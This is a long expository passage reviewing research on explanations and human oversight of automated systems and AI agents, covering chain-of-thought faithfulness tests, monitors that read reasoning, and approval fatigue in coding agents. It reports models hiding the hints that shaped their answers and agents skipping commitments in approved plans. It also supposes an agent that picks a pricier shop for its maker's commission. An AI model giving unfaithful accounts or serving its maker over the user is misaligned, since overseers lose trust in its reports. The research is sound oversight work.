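Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps people decide only as far as it lets them verify that the advice is right. Seeing how the system reasoned is not enough. People can verify a highlighted route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. But they can't verify a predicted flight delay from a chart of the factors behind it, because every factor may be correct and the flight may still leave on time. Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. If they are right, better explanations can reduce overreliance only to a limited extent.

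The vehicle task is somewhere in between. The aid's errors appeared on the display, and the students had the correct information on the map. But an error was often a missing symbol, which is easy to overlook. The students first had to work out which symbols on the map mattered, then look for each one on the chart.

The aid also made a mistake in 10% of the missions where its advice was correct, but the mistake was too small to change which vehicle was better. A student who rejected every plan with an error would have rejected some good ones. An explanation therefore has to make clear both that there is an error and whether it changes the recommendation.

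The operator also needs a source that doesn't share the system's mistake. If the map and the aid had both relied on the same outdated weather report, the chart would have matched the map and the plan could still have been wrong. The explanation must also match what the system did, or it may look sound when the advice is not.

The 737 crew that missed its descent could have checked a message showing the stored cruising altitude against their instructions from air traffic control. A message that the aircraft was following its programmed profile would also have been true, but it would have sounded reassuring without giving them anything to check.

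Vasconcelos and colleagues tried making errors even more obvious. In one version, the highlighted route stopped when it hit a wall, and in another, it turned blue after crossing the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue warning accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, each facing about three wrong suggestions, the true rate is probably not zero. But the result suggests that people rarely accept advice when they can plainly see it is wrong.

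Software that can tell that its route crosses a wall could look for another route instead of just marking the error, so marking errors is most useful when a separate check can find a problem but can't resolve it. In the vehicle task, a second program could compare the map with the aid's chart and highlight any condition the aid had left out. The operator would still have to decide whether the omission mattered, and might start rejecting good plans if most of the highlighted omissions were harmless.

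### What the remedies cost

A simpler approach is to show how confident the aid is in each recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this by telling about half of their students whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels were accurate, and the students knew what they meant:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| How often the advice was right | 60% | 90% |
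| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Bias c | −0.23 | −0.53 |

The students clearly used the labels, but overall they did no better than students who never saw them. They agreed more readily when the label showed high confidence, but were no better at telling the aid's right advice from its wrong advice. The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to study the reasons more closely. If it had, the labels should have helped more with the fuller display, but they did not.

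Fok and Weld distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it, and whether accepting wrong advice counts as a failure depends on which one uses. A student who is right 83% of the time alone has good reason to accept advice from an aid that is right 90% of the time. Judged by strategy, even accepting one of the aid's confident mistakes can be sensible, though it is still dangerous if that mistake causes an accident.

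McGuirl and Sarter had more success in an earlier experiment with pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Information about the aid's current confidence made the pilots less likely to accept wrong advice. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Some reported doing so, which meant they also rejected such advice when it was correct. When advice is right 60% of the time, as in the vehicle task, always rejecting it would do more harm than good.

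Another approach is to let operators ask for reasons, since people may pay more attention to information they have chosen. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about a fifth never chose it. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than always having either display.

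In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display more often for missions they expected to be difficult. But those were not necessarily the missions where the aid was wrong, since it could also miss something on a mission that looked easy. Students also had to choose before they saw the recommendation, so they could not ask for reasons in response to one that looked odd. In the second experiment they could open the fuller display at any time, but the display still brought no improvement. Workload ratings rose in the first experiment, perhaps because deciding whether to ask took effort, but not in the second.

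Raising the stakes can make people more careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Loft and colleagues found that when bad decisions cost participants more money, they checked the aid more often and rejected more of its wrong advice, but reported a higher workload. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used a similar penalty and found no effect. Operators responsible for aircraft or people already have strong reasons to avoid mistakes, so designers may not be able to add much motivation. They could still mark the decisions where an error would do the most harm, so that operators know where to focus.

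If people agree too readily with recommendations, a designer could leave the recommendation out and show only the information behind it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tried this with 142 students:

| | With recommendation | Without recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen | 89% | 85% |
| Time for a correct decision | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
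| Correctly judged whether the display was accurate | 93% | 94% |

Without a recommendation, people were slightly better at judging the display's accuracy, which suggests they looked at it more closely. But they chose worse vehicles and took longer. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

These figures cover all the missions, and the recommendation was right in 82.5% of them, so they mostly reflect missions where people were right to follow it. They don't show whether people avoided more of the serious mistakes when they had to choose for themselves. A designer worried about a rare, disastrous error would need to measure how people do in those cases separately.

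Designers can also make people think before they agree, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance but also made people accept correct advice less often. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, much as in the robotic convoy experiment.

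An operator with an urgent decision may also not have time for the delay. In that case, it would make more sense to show, next to the recommendation, the one fact that would reveal a serious error, such as the distance at which two aircraft will pass. Separate software should calculate that fact, so that it doesn't repeat the first program's mistake.

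## What if the explanation does not match what the system does?

Suppose an automated car brakes and shows the reason on its dashboard. That message can fail in three ways:

| Failure | Message on the dashboard | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| No content | "Braking because the system has decided to brake" | The passenger already knew that the car was braking |
| Wrong description | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | The person crossing is on foot |
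| Wrong cause | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | A pedestrian is crossing, but the car braked because the vehicle ahead did |

A passenger is least likely to notice the error when the explanation gives the wrong cause, because they can look up and see the pedestrian it refers to. They will then expect the car to brake for the next pedestrian, and it may not if there is no vehicle ahead.

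An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the system's behaviour, even if it is wrong about the world. If a car brakes because its camera system misclassified a pedestrian as a cyclist, a message that it braked for a cyclist is faithful and would help an engineer find the fault.

### Reasons with no content

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

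Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who in the scenario wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got placebo explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and were shown how certain the recommendation was.

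| | No explanation | Placebo explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in each group, these numbers only suggest an effect. The placebo explanations also had some content, because one of them promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them.

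The full explanations described calculations that never took place, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it. The people who read these explanations could not have known this, and all ten trusted the app.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none, so researchers should compare new explanations with a placebo. In their chess tutor, the placebo for one move was "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful version was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Several trust experiments in earlier sections compared an explanation only with silence or a bare recommendation, so they can't show how much of the extra trust came from the explanation's content.

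### Wrong descriptions of the road

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people short videos of a simulated automated car. Each person saw nine traffic situations three times. The car drove identically and lawfully each time, but its explanation was accurate, gave the wrong reason, or gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanation with both errors was that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

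| Average rating (0–10, except where shown) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All differences between versions were significant (p < .001). Explanations that gave the wrong action lowered confidence by almost half a point more when following them would have led the car into an accident.

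Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell when the explanations were wrong, even though the driving had not changed. Some loss of confidence seems reasonable, because a wrong message may mean that the car has misidentified something. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may brake correctly this time but misjudge the next person's speed. The fault may instead be only in the software that writes the messages, which would not affect the driving, but a passenger can't tell which it is.

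The study measured what people said they would do rather than their actual behaviour. Errors were also easier to spot because participants saw the same scene with different explanations and were watching the road. A passenger looking at a phone might never notice that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian. People may also be more forgiving when they can't check a description at the time, as they seem to have been with Kox's robot at the riverbed.

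### Reading a reason from a plan and writing one

The route-planning robot in the section on model reconciliation took route B because route A was blocked. Software can read that reason from the entry that made the planner rule out A. Engineers can test the reason by changing the entry and running the planner again, as they would with the 737's stored altitude. If the software reports only entries that affected the choice, its explanation may leave out something important, but it can't include a reason that played no part in the choice.

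A language model has no such entry to read. It produces text piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training, and it produces explanations of its own answers in the same way. Those patterns include the reasons people usually give for such answers, so the model can write a plausible explanation whether or not the reason it gives affected the answer.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model processes it along with the question. But the model can also base its answer on something in the question that the text never mentions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that, of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought, 17 treated them as a way to make the system interpretable.

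Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a compromise in which the model translates a problem into a program and ordinary software runs it to get the answer. The answer then certainly follows from the program, but this doesn't show why the model wrote that program and not another. The method works only for problems that can be expressed as programs.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually change something in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

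1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In the cases that remain, the hint very probably changed the answer, so a faithful account should include it.

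Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the stated reasoning did not mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two later models that were specially trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so an operator can't take length as a sign of openness. When further training made models use such hints more, their reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

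Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers had published them for anyone to download. In 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and larger models were not consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 36% |
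| An expert believes this is the answer | 54% |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question | 70% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% |

These percentages are inexact. Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning really acknowledged the hint, and a second method gave an overall rate of 83% for the same cases. For one model, the two methods gave 68% and 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here but 39% in the earlier test, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The results show that reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, but they don't establish a general rate.

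An operator who reads only a model's final answer would usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found signs of it in about 87% of the models' working notes but only 29% of their final answers.

### Driving models that write reasons before they steer

Some experimental driving systems use a similar approach. The model takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", and then produces a path for the car. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path depends on the sentence. They edited the sentences that four such models had written, for example by swapping left and right, and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, to allow for changes caused by wording alone.

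For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning moved the path about 3% as much, on average, as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless symbols moved the path about 16% as much. These models therefore seem to need some text, but its meaning makes little difference. Changing the meaning had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5, moving the path 14–19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

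A small effect means that an operator can't assume the written reason determined the path. It does not mean that the car drives badly. If someone changes the text to "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still stop.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker connection. Giving Alpamayo-1.5 reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene had no measurable effect on its path. These reasons were new rather than edited versions of the model's own, which may explain part of the difference.

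A system's decisions may depend more on other information than on the reasoning it gives. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed how well the models planned, but removing the navigation instructions and data about the car's motion made their planning much worse. A car using such a model might slow down mainly because it was already slowing, while its display shows a pedestrian as the reason.

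Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car went in the direction given in its text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes (93%), but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 (46%), about what chance would predict. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the check used only the side on which the path ended. A car that says it will move slightly right on a left-hand bend, and does, still ends up to the left and counts as a mismatch.

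Text had less influence on AutoVLA's path than on Alpamayo-1.5's, but it predicted the direction of AutoVLA's path much better. AutoVLA probably generates both the text and the path from the same information about the scene, so they usually agree even though the text has little effect on the path.

### What an incomplete account is good for

An operator may only need to predict what a system will do or notice when something is wrong. An explanation that leaves out a cause of the system's decision could still help with either.

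The best evidence on noticing a mismatch comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues were easy to use, while others took several steps to work out. METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. In all but three, the reasoning either showed the main steps or mentioned the clue.

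Another AI model then read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and caught 99.3% of the cases where the first model had used one. It did almost as well with easy clues, even though the first model often didn't mention them in its reasoning.

This is strong evidence that reasoning can be useful without being complete. But the detector gave a false alarm in 3.8% of cases where the model had solved the problem without misusing a clue. If a model misused a clue in 100 of 10,000 tasks, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so an operator would have to investigate nearly five alarms for each real case. METR's results held up against modest attempts to make models hide their reasoning, but it is not known whether they would hold up against stronger ones.

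*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers another reason to distinguish missing information from false information. The study sampled a model's reasoning many times for the same question. When a hint was attributed to a professor, one model's rate of faithful accounts rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. Its reasoning may often have left out the hint only because it was incomplete. More attempts made little difference with two other kinds of hint, and an operator normally sees only one explanation.

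For prediction, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other AI models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

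(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it provides 6 of the 20 possible percentage points of improvement, or 30%. Explanations helped for every model, with results ranging from 11% to 37% on this measure. But 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong when given them.

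Most of this help did not depend on the model having special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues used an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, it worked nearly as well. For the best Qwen 3 models, the improvement was 34% with their own explanations and 31% with another model's. A good guess at the reasons therefore gives most of the benefit. Explanations are still useful for prediction, but that usefulness is only weak evidence that they report real causes.

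People seem to gain less from explanations than AI models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Their confidence may have risen partly because they had already considered the questions once without explanations. Still, an operator who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate could be worse off, because they may stop checking.

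### Is a stated intention easier to check than a reason?

Operators should arguably trust statements made before an action more than reasons given afterwards. If a car announces that it will move left, anyone can see whether it does. After the action, the software can produce any reason that fits what happened, and often there is nothing to check that reason against.

Results from the driving models support the first half of this argument. Alpamayo-1.5 contradicted its stated direction in 84 scenes, and these mismatches were found only because the model had stated a direction first. In Kaufman's study, too, passengers lost more confidence when the car announced both the wrong action and the wrong reason than when only the reason was wrong.

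But this check covers only the action, not the reason for it. AutoVLA's text usually gave the right direction, but changing the text hardly affected the path. A car that announces "Moving left because of the stopped truck" and then moves left passes the check even if the truck had nothing to do with it. An operator who often sees the car do what it announced might come to trust its stated reasons too, without ever having tested them.

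Writing a reason before the answer doesn't make it faithful either. In the hint tests, the models wrote their reasoning first and still left out the hints. Hong and Roth compared reasoning that GPT-4 and two other models wrote before answering with justifications they wrote afterwards. AI models that used these explanations to predict further answers improved slightly more with the justifications. On a scale from 0 to 1, a weaker predictor's accuracy rose by an average of 0.315 with the justifications and 0.302 with the earlier reasoning. For a stronger predictor, the gains were 0.156 and 0.149. These differences are tiny, but they don't support the idea that earlier reasons are more informative.

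The argument also underestimates how far people can check a reason afterwards, using records from the time of the action and similar cases. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation looked sound by itself, and only the second case showed that the principle could not have been the whole reason.

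An operator can rarely run a second case during a mission, and may never be able to check the reason given for a single event if no records exist. A stated intention is therefore easier to check on the spot than a reason of either kind, which takes time and access to the system to test.

Even the easy check may come too late for a passenger, who can see that the car is going the wrong way only once it has started to move. Software could compare the stated direction with the planned path earlier, and hold back the message or slow the car if they disagree. To test the stated reason, engineers can edit the truck out of the camera images, as Manalu and colleagues did. In those tests, the models stopped mentioning the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

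## Does seeing an AI agent's plan help the person supervising it?

An AI agent built on a language model carries out a task by using software tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. Suppose someone asks it to buy museum tickets for Saturday. The model writes a plan, then calls a tool to open the museum's website. The tool returns the text of the page, which the model uses to choose its next call. If the page shows that the museum is closed on Saturday, the model may revise the plan. The agent repeats this process until it reports a result or stops to ask a question.

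The plan is an advance explanation, but it is also part of the agent's instructions, so an operator who edits it can change what the agent does. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent called Magentic-UI, which lets its operator step in at several points:

| Where the operator steps in | Example |
|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Use the museum's own website, not a reseller's |
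| Watching, and taking over the browser | Pick the date when the agent struggles with the calendar |
| Approving a step | Confirm the payment |
| Reviewing the result | Check that the tickets are for the right day |

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), experienced developers also described setting up agents to prevent particular mistakes before assigning them a task.

### Six everyday tasks

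He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how much it helps to involve people in planning, execution or both. They analysed results from 248 people recruited online who completed six tasks with a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early language model. One group could only watch. Another could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan. A third could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan, and a fourth could do both.

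Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, and counted a participant's trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

| Task | Rating of the agent's plan | Calibrated trust in plan: only watched | Calibrated trust in plan: fully involved | Correct result: only watched | Correct result: fully involved |
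|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11% | 27% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 21% | 17% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 10% | 7% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 75% | 6% | 22% |
| Average | | 51% | 50% | 54% | 56% |

User involvement helped when the plan or its execution had an error to fix. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. No one who was unable to edit the plan got a correct result. In the travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who controlled the execution could correct this, and got significantly better results.

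Editing also damaged good plans. For the alarms, it lowered the plan's quality and the share of correct results. People involved in both stages found the work more demanding, and involvement lowered their confidence.

It did not calibrate their trust. Half the plans were sound, so someone who trusted every plan would have scored 50%. Each of the four groups scored almost exactly that.

That score has a weakness, because a plan with a low rating can still work. The agent paid the credit card correctly 78% of the time when left alone, so people who trusted that plan had some reason to. The trip plan had the top rating but nearly always led to a wrong result. The score is therefore a better measure of whether people could spot flaws in a plan than of whether they could foresee the outcome. But involvement did not improve calibrated trust in the execution either. That trust score was about 65%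 in every group.

### How a wrong plan can look right

He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they were plausible. Each plan had clear, numbered steps that covered most of the request. An operator who compared the currency plan with the request would have found both transactions in it. The flaw was in how the software would turn the steps into actions, which a tutorial had covered but the plan didn't show. A missing detail, such as the rain symbol in the vehicle task, can be just as hard to notice.

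Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so carelessness can't be the whole reason. They may have checked the wording and order of the steps without considering what the agent would do with them.

The experiment did not test this account. Researchers could test it by giving people the same flawed plan as either a polished list or rough notes. If people trusted the polished version more, its appearance would be part of the cause. He and colleagues also suggest showing, beside each step of the plan, the action the agent expects to take. In the currency task, the operator would then have seen two transactions in the plan and only one action beside them.

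Another study seems to show that explanations help people judge plans. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to assess plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. The plans came from a language model, which was right half the time, and a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that provably reaches the goal and was always right. People accepted or rejected two plans from each, and on average judged 1.52 of the language model's two plans correctly. With explanations, this rose to 1.76 (p = .020), the same as for the classical planner.

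The explanations had no significant effect on trust, which depended much more on whether the plans were correct. Before learning whether a plan was correct, people rated their trust in the classical planner at 5.68 out of 7 and in the language model at 3.97.

However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and stated in each one whether the plan was correct. In one, they wrote that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved the fourth ball. People given explanations read this before deciding, while the others learned whether the plan was right only after deciding. The improvement therefore shows that most people use the answer when they are given it. Such explanations, like the marked errors in the maze experiment, would be most useful if they came from a separate checker.

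Chen and colleagues also let people ask the language model to revise part of its plan. Trust was somewhat higher and judgements were somewhat less accurate than with the basic version, though neither difference was significant. If the pattern is real, being able to request changes may reassure people without making the plan better.

### Developers reviewing plans for software

Coding agents now commonly offer a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes changes before making them. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, mostly professionals, about how they used these plans. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

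The researchers then built a system that marks the assumptions in a plan, lets developers comment on particular passages, and lists checks that the finished work must pass. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with this system and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
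| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Felt in control (out of 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Would let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

The developers also reported more trust in Waypoint and felt readier to hand work over to it, but a three-question quiz showed no significant difference in how well they understood the plans. A quiz this short could have missed a modest gain in understanding.

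Next, the agents implemented all 32 plans without help. They followed 42 of the 51 commitments that developers had added to the plans, missing two of 33 with Waypoint and seven of 18 with the ordinary modes. One developer had asked for a final check against every requirement, which the agent left in the plan but never carried out. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will do everything in an approved plan.

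Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but so did 16 that the agents wrote without a plan. The tests were incomplete, since one implementation passed without the planned web and mobile parts. It is therefore unclear whether ten more minutes of review led to better software. The review did give the developers a clearer record of what they wanted, which someone could later compare with the result.

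### Approving one action after another

An operator usually sees one plan but may see hundreds of requests to approve individual actions. Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally needed the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

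According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of plans. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice a dangerous request, the company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports a prediction in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

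These figures come from the product's developer, and the testers were not risking their own files. The figures also show how many dangerous commands each method caught but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked. But even if people are several times more careful with their own work, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

Anthropic responded by introducing automated approval as an option in March 2026, then making it the default from 14 August for new sessions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A separate program reviews each action. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

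Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that the automated check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many users no longer approve each action an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

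Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who don't approve actions beforehand have more to correct later. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Others interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures show that people were sometimes watching, but they don't measure how many serious mistakes people missed.

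The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions can reach an operator who isn't watching, but only if the agent detects that it needs help.

An independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that 30.8% of the software practitioners it surveyed reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees did not always read the agent's reasoning closely, because it was too long or took too much attention.

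### Checking the finished work

People who skip the steps may plan to catch mistakes at the end. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the defect unfixed.

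Most participants had done some checking, but often in ways that could miss the error. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the provided example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

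A detailed record of the agent's steps does not solve the problem. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI, ten of the 12 completed attempts to compare the cost of aquarium passes produced a wrong answer. In another task, according to the record, the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The operator believed this, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then compared several ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and how the agent had handled them. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the process had looked reasonable. A final design that stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped 12 people find errors faster but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. They were also more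 confident in the agent when they missed an error.

### The argument from agency law

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an AI agent should explain itself before it acts, especially if the action can't be undone. Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Desai and Riedl use it to identify problems that software should avoid, but they don't want courts to treat software as a legal agent.

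Instructions rarely state every limit on an agent's authority. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to get an urgent document to an office by 9 a.m. tomorrow. The agent pays $150 for delivery, then reports the cost. If it then explains that it chose this service because the request was urgent and set no price limit, the user might still have time to cancel the order. If the agent explained its plan beforehand, the user could add a price limit before the agent spent anything.

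The example contains another mistake, which Desai and Riedl don't mention. The agent promises delivery before 10 a.m. in its message, although the user asked for 9 a.m. An explanation of the price would not reveal this, so an advance explanation should also include the expected result.

Agency law also requires loyalty to the person the agent represents. An AI agent with a $450 limit might buy a record player for $350 when another shop sells the same one for $300, because the agent's maker earns a commission from the more expensive shop. An advance explanation would expose this only if it gave the real reason, and it may well not.

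Desai and Riedl call the best time for an agent to explain itself an open area of research. It could do so during planning, before carrying out the plan, after some or all of its actions, or at the end. They also warn that confirming every action may frustrate users. They argue for what users should be able to control, but don't test whether people use that control well. The driving experiment on asking permission doesn't show this either, because the car never proposed anything wrong.

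### How often should an agent stop?

Checking too rarely can also waste time, because the agent may build more work on a mistake before anyone catches it. In a 48-person experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), checking at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each step takes one minute, a check takes c minutes, each step has a small probability e of going wrong, and a mistake spoils all the work until the next check. If the operator checks every n steps, the average cost per step is roughly

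c/n + e × n/2

where c/n is time spent checking and e × n/2 is time spent redoing work. The cost is lowest when n = √(2c ÷ e). With one-minute checks and a 2% chance of error, the operator should check every ten steps. If the agent makes a quarter as many errors, every 20 steps is enough. This assumes that the operator always notices the error, which the experiments show is far too optimistic.

The calculation doesn't apply to an irreversible action, because the operator can't recover from a mistake by redoing the work. The agent should stop and ask before such an action even if errors are rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking only about these would mean one request for every 125 actions. But a language model made these estimates, and an action can look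 reversible when it isn't, as when an agent deletes a file that has no backup.

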